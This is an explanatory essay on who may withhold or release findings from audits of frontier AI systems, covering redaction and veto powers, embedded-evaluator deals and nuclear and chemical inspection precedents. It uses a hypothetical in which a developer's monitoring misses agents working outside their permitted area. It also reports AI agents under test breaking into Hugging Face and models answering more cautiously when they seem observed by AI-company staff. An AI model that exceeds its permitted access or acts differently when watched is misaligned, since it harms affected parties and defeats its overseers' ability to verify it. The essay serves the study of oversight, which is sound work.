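# Who may withhold or release findings from multi-party audits of AI systems

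## How a finding passes from an audit team to the public

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI systems, test them before release, and several now let outsiders test them too. Some outside tests measure what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for conduct that nobody asked for, such as lying, or examine the company's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. The outsiders then write a report of their findings. The terms of the job, which differ from one to the next, determine who can read the report and how much of it they can see. Evaluators told NPR that the field has no standards for what a report includes.

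A contract between one company and one evaluator can settle who may withhold or release findings. The question becomes political once several companies or governments want to audit one another, because each will sometimes be audited and sometimes want to know what an audit of another party found.

An audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the conduct of whoever builds or runs it. The audit team carries out the audit and writes the report. The audited party is the developer or state under examination. The team collects evidence, such as test results, system logs, internal documents and interview notes, and the conclusions it draws from that evidence are its findings. Evidence and findings can need different treatment, since a company may have a good reason to keep a log secret but not to withhold what the log shows.

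A joint verification body is an organisation whose members are developers or states. It sends out audit teams and receives their reports. Its chair runs the meetings and usually sets the agenda, and so can keep a report off it.

In a hypothetical example, such a body has seven members: three states and four developers, A, B, C and D. Developer A has told the others that its monitoring catches nearly every case in which one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) works outside the area where it has permission. The body sends a team, which stages forty such cases. A's monitoring misses twenty-eight, and the team concludes that A cannot reliably tell when its agents leave their permitted area. The logs of the forty cases are the evidence, and the team's conclusion is the finding. The finding is serious because the other six members may have been relying on A's assurance.

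### From access to release

An audit team negotiates its access before anyone knows what it will find, and the company is usually in the stronger position. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and, according to NPR, ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for such work, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more. Time is only one part of access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that even a million documents are useless if the auditors cannot talk to the staff.

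Poor access weakens a finding before anyone writes it down, even if nobody censors it. With twenty-eight misses in forty trials, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for A's true miss rate (by Wilson's method) runs from about 55 to 82 per cent. If the team has time for only ten trials and the monitoring misses seven, the proportion is the same but the interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. The team can then no longer say with 95 per cent confidence that A misses more than half.

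The system may also behave differently for auditors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, varied who a model seemed to be talking to while keeping the task the same. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to employees of AI companies.

The next question is what the team may take off A's premises. If the forty logs stay on A's computers, the team drafts from its notes, and if A later disputes whether case 17 was really a miss, only A can check the log. A may want to keep the logs because they could contain trade secrets or show an attacker which cases go undetected. Leaks also pose a risk specific to AI, because developers may train later systems on the test material, and the test would then no longer measure what it was designed to measure. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open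 questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an argument by Canada's AI safety institute for as much openness as possible about what evaluators do, combined with "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards.

Someone then has to write the report. Whoever has editorial control decides its wording, emphasis and conclusions, and this power matters more than outsiders tend to expect. They could describe twenty-eight misses in forty as "A cannot reliably tell when its agents leave their bounds" or as "A's monitoring has room for improvement". Both are compatible with the result, but only the first would make developer B reconsider relying on A.

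The audited party normally sees the draft first, to check the facts. This step is useful to audit teams because it can make their findings harder to attack. For example, A might point out that six of the twenty-eight misses happened on an old version of its monitoring, which it had already replaced. If the team agrees and drops those six cases, the count becomes twenty-two misses in thirty-four, or about 65 per cent instead of 70. A might also write in the margin that "cannot reliably tell" is unfair. That comment is not a factual correction, though it will probably arrive in the same document and the same tone.

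Redaction, the removal of specified information before release, follows the check. The report then needs approval from the team's organisation, the audited party, the chair, or the members by a vote. Some evaluators publish their reports in full on their own websites. In other cases the public learns of the work from a system card, the document that a company issues with a new model. NPR notes that system cards can give few details of how the evaluators reached a result. A body can also issue a restricted report, sending the full text only to named recipients, such as its members or a regulator. Nobody else can read the findings unless a public version accompanies it.

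### Five powers over one report

People who argue about whether a company should "control" an audit report often have different powers in mind. A company can hold any one of at least five powers without the others, including the power to comment on the report, redact it, delay it, approve it or veto it.

A party with the power to comment can tell the audit team what it thinks, and the team may ignore it. But the team may want to be invited back the next year, and many polite comments on a draft can gradually weaken its wording without anyone ordering a change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also said that it takes no other payment from those companies and chooses its own methods. METR deserves credit for the disclosure,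 which NPR quotes, but the same incentive would affect any team that depends on an invitation.

Redacting part of a finding can hide how serious it is. If Developer A strikes "twenty-eight of forty" and leaves "some cases", readers cannot distinguish a near-perfect system from a broken one. The grounds for redaction therefore matter as much as the power to redact. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators working inside the company should have the right to publish. On the terms Krywko describes, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The permitted grounds are still broad. Developer A could say that its monitoring tool's miss rate is proprietary, or that publishing it would show attackers how much effort they need, and either claim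 might be true. A redaction notice that states that something is missing, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it at least lets readers know how much to trust the rest.

The power to delay publication can serve a good purpose. If A needs three weeks to repair its monitoring, publishing on the first day mainly helps those who would exploit the gap. Delay becomes a problem when it has no end date or outlasts the decision that the finding was meant to inform. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. On that schedule, a thirty-day hold means that the public gets the model before the report.

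Approval and veto powers can both keep a report unpublished, but they differ in what happens when nobody acts. Where release needs approval, the report waits until whoever holds that power says yes. A chair can therefore block it by never putting it on the agenda, without giving a reason or admitting to a decision. Under a veto, the report is published on the scheduled day unless one person or member objects, and others can ask who objected. Approval may also rest with a group in which no single member can block release, such as a simple majority of the seven, which would need four votes. A rule of unanimous approval gives every member a veto, including A.

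A veto can cover the whole report or a single finding. The narrower veto is easier to miss because, if A strikes one finding, the body can still publish ninety accurate pages on A's careful record-keeping and good staff training.

One power can also have the same effect as another. Suppose A has no veto, and the team may publish whatever it likes once it has "resolved" A's comments. If the agreement sets no deadline, A can use its comments to delay publication indefinitely, which has the same effect as a veto. A also has an effective veto if it may redact confidential information and decide what counts as confidential. Readers therefore learn little from a promise that the company has "no veto" unless they also know about the other four powers.

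### What exists in December 2026

No one appears to have set up a body like the one in the example. Coverage of the US-China talks and of the companies' own pledges, up to late November 2026, describes no joint verification body for frontier AI and no agreed inspection rules.

Most audits cover a single company, at that company's invitation. Sometimes the evaluators work from outside, and since mid-September there has also been an arrangement for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture already has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. Audits that cover more than one developer are rarer. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and each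 published its own results, but they did not create a standing organisation to repeat the work.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of large AI companies and unveiled the White House Accord, a voluntary document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. It included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the companies' safety practices. As NPR describes it, the clause includes no duty to publish the auditor's conclusions and names no one to settle disputes over redactions. Each company could therefore honour the pledge with a report that only its own management reads.

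Governments cooperate mainly on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes have run joint tests, in which several of them run the same kinds of test on the same models, largely to learn how to make their results comparable. They met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first shared guidance, *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluations, in which a computer grades a model's answers, and gives careful advice on matters such as choosing a benchmark and checking the automatic grader against human judges. It does not cover tests of AI agents, adversarial tests of safeguards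 or the interpretation of results, all of which the team in the example would be doing. The guidance helps evaluators run tests well, but it gives nobody a right to enter a laboratory or to publish over a developer's objection.

A wider body would most need the agreement of the United States and China, which held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, inside their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. As of 17 November,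 public statements had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could exchange these practices without either side learning anything about a particular laboratory. Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026),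 from the aggregator BigGo Finance, went further and reported agreement on "minimum guardrails", but its brief account mentions no inspections.

Verification is still far off. The one concrete understanding to come out of Shenzhen has no monitoring, so there are no findings to release or withhold. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

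China and the United States set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries would presumably have to agree on such duties before any joint inspections, because inspectors need requirements to check systems against. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position would be hard to reconcile with a joint body that could publish a finding against an American company over the company's objection.

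## The case for leaving release to the audit team

The simplest rule would let the audit team publish on its own authority. The audited party could still check the draft for errors and ask the team to remove dangerous details, and the chair and the members could disagree publicly. None of them could block or reword the team's conclusions.

The argument for this rule starts with the audited party's interest in keeping bad findings private. If the public learns that Developer A missed twenty-eight of forty cases, A may lose customers, and the other members of the joint body may stop relying on its assurances. A can avoid both losses if the report is never released. Even honest managers may prefer that, because they may sincerely believe that the test was unfair or that their engineers will have fixed the problem by next month, though they would probably be slower to think of such reasons if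 the report were about Developer B.

In his September essay, Amodei conceded that although his company Anthropic's documents on its models already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outside audit team takes that choice away from the company only if the company does not decide what the team's report includes when it is released.

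Readers cannot see what a company has cut from a report. If A removes the finding about its monitoring, what remains looks like a report from a team that found no problem there. Readers also have little to compare the report with. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

If a party benefits from withholding findings and nobody else can see what was cut, then a report that party could have stopped is weak evidence, even when favourable. The case for leaving release to the audit team depends on this conclusion, which holds in some cases but not in all.

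### How much a favourable report proves

Suppose a reader thinks that A's monitoring is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that an audit reaches the right verdict nine times in ten. A favourable report that nobody could have stopped raises the reader's confidence that the monitoring is sound from 50 to 90 per cent. If A can veto individual findings and vetoes every unfavourable one, the report will be favourable whether or not the monitoring is sound, so a reader who knows this stays at 50 per cent.

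If there is only one audit, and A must publish all of it or none, A's veto can keep an unfavourable report from the reader but doesn't weaken a favourable one. A favourable report still justifies 90 per cent confidence, because the reader would have seen it with or without the veto. Favourable reports become weaker evidence when A can commission several audits and release the one it likes. With three audits whose errors are independent, an unsound system gets at least one favourable verdict about 27 per cent of the time, and the reader's confidence should drop to about 79 per cent. With ten audits, it should drop to about 61 per cent.

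An honest developer also has a reason to give up its veto. Even if A's monitoring works, a report that A could have edited will do little to convince B of that, because readers cannot tell whether A used its veto to hide unfavorable findings.

### What the companies promised and the evaluators asked for

Amodei made that offer on 12 September 2026. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that under his plan, embedded evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. They would also report incidents and check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

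Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. It wanted labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while labs could protect sensitive information. Assessors' control and labs' right to protect information conflict whenever a finding contains sensitive information. In early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

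On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions. Its more than one hundred signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio also signed, and were in effect proposing terms for their own employers' work.

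The first condition is independence. Evaluators should keep "full editorial control" and disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. Accenture does not seem to meet this condition, given its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

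The signatories also want companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff. In a joint verification body, this would amount to giving team members who reject the adopted conclusions the right to publish a minority report.

The third condition, transparency, is the most relevant to release. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. They should also allow findings and evidence to be released publicly, subject only to a time-limited redaction process. Redactions may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

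The time limit would stop Developer A from using comments to hold up a draft indefinitely, though the signatories set no number of days. The list of interests leaves out legal privilege, which Amodei's version would let a company protect, but it includes intellectual property, and A could still claim that its miss rate qualifies. The word "critical" is meant to prevent such claims. But the signatories named nobody to decide what is critical, and if A decides alone, it keeps much of its veto.

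The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. At an October 2024 workshop, Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, had already listed the lack of such protection among auditors' main problems, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024).

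Under the last condition, evaluators would get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees. Employees need protection for those conversations too, but the fourth condition covers only evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information, as reported in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an audit team that is free to publish will have fewer findings to release if employees will not talk to it.

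### Mistakes and secrets

Under this rule, nobody can stop an audit team from publishing mistaken findings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) rightly treats this as a serious weakness in the study. But the team had disclosed in its report that it relied on unreliable agents, so readers could discount the conclusions accordingly.

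Even careful tests may not show much about how a system behaves in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the specific test settings. The team in the example could be right about its forty staged cases and still misjudge how A's monitoring performs on a normal working day.

A veto is a poor remedy for such mistakes. If A can block whatever it considers mistaken, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that make it look good. A's engineers will quickly notice that six of the misses came from an old version of the monitoring, but they have much less reason to point out that the team staged only easy cases. Published comments from A, or a second team with the same access, would be a better remedy.

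Neither would undo the harm that a false finding causes before anyone corrects it. Anthropic and OpenAI may both be heading for very large stock market listings, and one bad week could cost either of them a great deal of money. In a joint body, a state that reads a false finding that A broke its word might drop its own commitments. Supporters of leaving release to the audit team can't fully answer this objection. The most they can offer without giving A a veto seems to be a short, fixed period for A to check the facts, with its reply printed beside the finding.

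Reuters reported that the companies also fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but a veto over the report would not prevent such a leak, since an evaluator can pass information to a competitor without publishing anything. Limits on what the team sees and whom it may tell address the problem more directly.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest in practice to letting the audit team decide what to release. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs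 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that the six team members have signed binding agreements, and that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

A week later, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad, a professor of international law at the University of Oklahoma, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. On publication rights alone, the answer depends on the evaluator, because METR can publish without approval but SecureBio, which Anthropic placed in the lowest of three access tiers, cannot. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review.

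OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another evaluator, places a subtler limit on what the evaluator can publish. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The attestation rule usefully guards against office rumour, but it also gives OpenAI control over a whole class of evidence. This would be much worse if Apollo could not tell readers when OpenAI had refused to attest.

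### Evaluators with ties of their own

The case for leaving release to the audit team assumes that the team has no stake in the result. The Forum has tried to ensure this with AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". In its letter, the Forum offers the standard as an example of the terms it wants and cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

AEF-1 requires that the company providing the system has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It also requires the evaluator to clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation, including a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator. For each evaluation, the evaluator completes a checklist based on these rules, which asks whether anyone on the team also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

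The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman reviewed these rules on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found many gaps. The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually consider a longer period. PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

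Bak-Coleman gives three examples. He reports that one evaluator in an assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o documentation later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist does not mention his old job. None of this shows that anyone skewed a conclusion. In the first case, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about the assessment, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist did not require it.

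The best defence of AEF-1 is that its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to cover a recent job or a pending offer, regardless of what the checklist asks. But a general duty leaves evaluators to judge which of their own ties matter, and specific questions exist because people judge that badly. Bak-Coleman describes only one response from people involved in the project. They pointed him to AEF-1 after reading an earlier post of his, before he made this criticism.

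His other main complaint is that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by that company's rival. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would call for disclosure rather than disqualification.

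This gap may be minor for one company's audit, but a joint verification body would face it in every audit. If companies A, B, C and D all fund the body, A's competitors partly pay any team that examines A, and B may gain as much from a harsh report as A gains from having the findings withheld. Letting A choose the team would be no better, because a right to publish means less when the audited company picks the people who hold it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' teams.

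Medicine has a partial solution. Bak-Coleman cites the policy of two American heart associations, which lets a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Under the same rule, a former engineer from B could help stage the forty cases but could not vote on whether the report says that A "cannot reliably tell" when its agents leave their permitted area.

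## The case for requiring the audited party's consent

Developer A could trust that the audit team is unbiased and still object to letting it decide what the public reads about A's systems. Most of the information in the report belongs to A or its customers. If the team misjudges what is safe to release, A and its customers bear the loss, while the team loses little beyond A's goodwill. On this view, a party that gives auditors access must be able to withhold information, and nothing in the report should be published until A agrees.

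Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a joint body that withholds a log can still release it later. A often knows better than its visitors which details are sensitive. Suppose the report mentions in one chapter that A trained its newest model for ninety days, and in another that it used 100,000 chips at about 40 per cent of their capacity. Neither detail looks sensitive. But if each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, a rival can multiply the figures (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) and learn that the model took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute, the computing power a company uses, as an example of commercially sensitive information that it can't share publicly. A's engineers would probably notice this problem in the draft, but an outside team might miss it.

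The audited party should see the draft and mark any findings that concern it. Whether it should also decide if those findings are released depends on what it is trying to protect.

### What a developer has to protect

The most familiar reason to require consent is to protect trade secrets. A technique that A developed through a year of failed experiments may fit in a paragraph, and a competitor who reads it can use the technique without repeating those experiments. Auditors can't always avoid such material. A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If A's monitoring relies on an unusual method, the team may have to describe that method to explain why the monitoring missed twenty-eight cases.

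Security is a separate concern, because thieves and attackers can read a published report. The report might describe how A stores its model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. That could help a thief copy the weights and run the model without A's controls. A detailed account of the twenty-eight misses could also help attackers learn which actions go unnoticed.

The audited party's logs may contain a client's contracts or a patient's records. The audited party promised them confidentiality, and it can't waive that promise on their behalf just because an auditor finds the records useful.

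Evaluators may also remember confidential information after they leave a lab. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, the design of their internal parts, from METR's embedded team because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Reuters learned of two other precautions under discussion in October. A lab's employees could watch the embedded team as it works, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could be barred from working at another at the same time. Observers would make leaks less likely but would also make it harder for employees to talk candidly to the team.

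The last ground applies only to dangerous technology. A report on how a company builds powerful systems could help others build them faster, including others who take less care. Anthropic relied on this argument when METR published its audit of the company's pace of development on 5 November 2026. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, posted a statement the same day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he thought it would be wrong to reveal exactly what was driving the speedup, because the information was commercially sensitive and because revealing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He defended the decision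 as a trade-off and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

McCandlish's argument about the roadmap deserves to be taken seriously because it appeals to everybody's safety and would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors. But Anthropic does have competitors, and the same redactions protect its lead. An outsider can't tell whether a given line was redacted because it was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable, and often it will have been both.

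### What the companies sought in October

These concerns turned into demands for strict editorial control, which Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking on 5 October, according to Reuters' sources. By 8 October, one source said, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced the agreement under which it cannot veto METR's findings.

Reuters also saw a contract between a lab and a firm that evaluates its models. It contains language of a kind that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such terms are normal in the technology industry and may be harmless, depending largely on how the contract defines "confidential information", which Reuters does not report. If the definition covers everything the team learns on A's premises, A can block even the team's conclusion about A's monitoring.

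Anthropic replied that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides build a working relationship and the evaluators learn how its models work.

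OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI did not specify in that reply who decides what is confidential.

Anthropic has good reason to be more careful with new evaluators than with established ones. According to Clubic, newer partners have narrower publication rights until Anthropic has checked that they can keep information confidential and have the necessary skills and resources. It is less clear why this caution should extend to their conclusions. Anthropic could ask a new evaluator to submit every sensitive number for clearance and still let it say that a risk assessment was unconvincing. The approval requirement also covers SecureBio, which Reuters notes had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic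 risk report. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, so the danger of the subject may be a better reason for caution than the newness of the relationship.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published more than a year earlier, sets out practices for outside assessment that its members use or have considered. Under these practices, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". They provide only the minimum information necessary and protect intellectual property such as training data and weights. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, follow strict data-handling rules, and must show that they can use privileged access responsibly before they receive it.

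These practices mostly concern what goes into an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum says that protocols for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information still need work, and it lists "independence of judgment" as a feature of effective assessments. Its members' stated practice therefore supports close control over access, but it does not amount to a claim that developers should approve conclusions.

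The Forum's account of why developers hire assessors helps show when such a claim would be reasonable. Some assessors supplement a developer's own staff, for example by designing a biology test for internal use. The developer is then a client buying advice, and most clients may keep advice to themselves. If A hires experts to help it improve its monitoring, it can fairly keep their memo private. Other assessors check whether a developer's safety claims are correct. If A has told six other members that its monitoring works, and the joint body sends a team to check, A's consent should count for less because those six members need the answer.

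### What states demanded of nuclear and chemical inspectors

States insisted on similar protections long before AI companies did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its safeguards agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153.

Paragraph 5 of that text requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information that it learns through its work. It may not publish what it obtains or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, which is made up of selected member states, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the work requires. It may also publish summarised information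 about the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree.

That last rule requires the state's consent even for a summary, so it strongly supports Developer A's position. Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can have inspectors examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of sending it to the agency. Developer A would be asking for much the same protection if it kept the forty logs on its own computers.

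But the agency does not need the state's consent to report the most serious conclusion. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, the Board may use its powers under the IAEA's statute, which include reporting non-compliance to all members of the agency and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. States therefore kept control over publishing details about their nuclear material but accepted that others could report them for breaking the rules.

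The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes a similar distinction in more detail. Its Confidentiality Annex treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the head of the inspecting organisation judges that disclosure could cause damage. The organisation may release any information with the express consent of the state concerned, and it may publish general information about how the convention is working if its governing bodies decide to. Otherwise, it may release confidential information only as the convention requires and through procedures that the member states have approved. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

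The convention also provides for managed access, a set of techniques that let inspectors check a site without seeing everything in it. Its detailed rules for managed access cover challenge inspections, which one member can demand when it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

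That duty stops the host from gaining by concealment. Suppose A withholds ten of the forty logs, and the team finds twenty-one misses in the thirty it can read. If A shows by some other means that its monitoring caught all ten hidden cases, the miss rate is twenty-one in forty, or about 53 per cent. If A shows nothing, the team can report that the rate is between 53 and 78 per cent. Either way, the team can report that A's monitoring missed more than half of the forty cases, while A keeps the ten logs private.

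After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host sees a draft of the report and may identify information unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want circulated. The inspecting organisation has discretion over the host's proposed changes but adopts them where possible. The final report, which goes to every member state, contains the factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the host gave. These rules are a promising model for a joint AI body, but they are largely untested because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

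Both systems also differ from A's proposal in the timing of consent. A state agrees to the rules when it joins, and it can't withdraw that agreement for one embarrassing report. Developer A wants to consent again each time, after it has read the findings. The argument that A may set its own terms because it invited the team in would be weaker if A had joined a body with fixed rules, or if a law required the audit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed in November that American legislation should include embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. If it did, companies could still argue for protecting particular information, but not on the ground that they had let the evaluators in voluntarily.

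### Consent to facts and consent to conclusions

The treaties suggest testing the consent view by separating control over facts from control over conclusions. A could ask to control the release of facts, such as its logs, the design of its monitoring and the names of its customers. It could also ask to control the release of the conclusion that it "cannot reliably tell when its agents leave their permitted area". Most of A's grounds justify control only over facts.

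Protecting trade secrets is one reason to require the consent of the audited party, A. But a competitor who reads the audit's conclusion learns that A has a problem, not how A built anything. A may rightly object that the competitor will quote the conclusion to A's customers, which could cost A a good deal of money. But that harm occurs because the finding is unfavourable, and both Amodei's September pledge and the Apollo agreement that thezvi quotes rule that out as a reason to redact.

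The need to protect weights and customers' data also justifies withholding only facts, not the team's conclusion, which can be stated without revealing either. A's consent isn't the relevant one for customers' data, and the team should leave a patient's records out of the report even if A would agree to publish them.

The fear that evaluators will carry knowledge to rivals calls for secrecy agreements like the chemical inspectors', whoever controls the report.

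It is harder to protect safeguards by withholding only specific facts, because the conclusion itself can help attackers. If they learn that A's monitoring misses most cases, they know A is worth trying, even if they never see any logs. But the danger should shrink once A repairs the monitoring, so it justifies delaying release until a set date, not a permanent veto. If A can't repair the monitoring, the other members have even more reason to know about the weakness.

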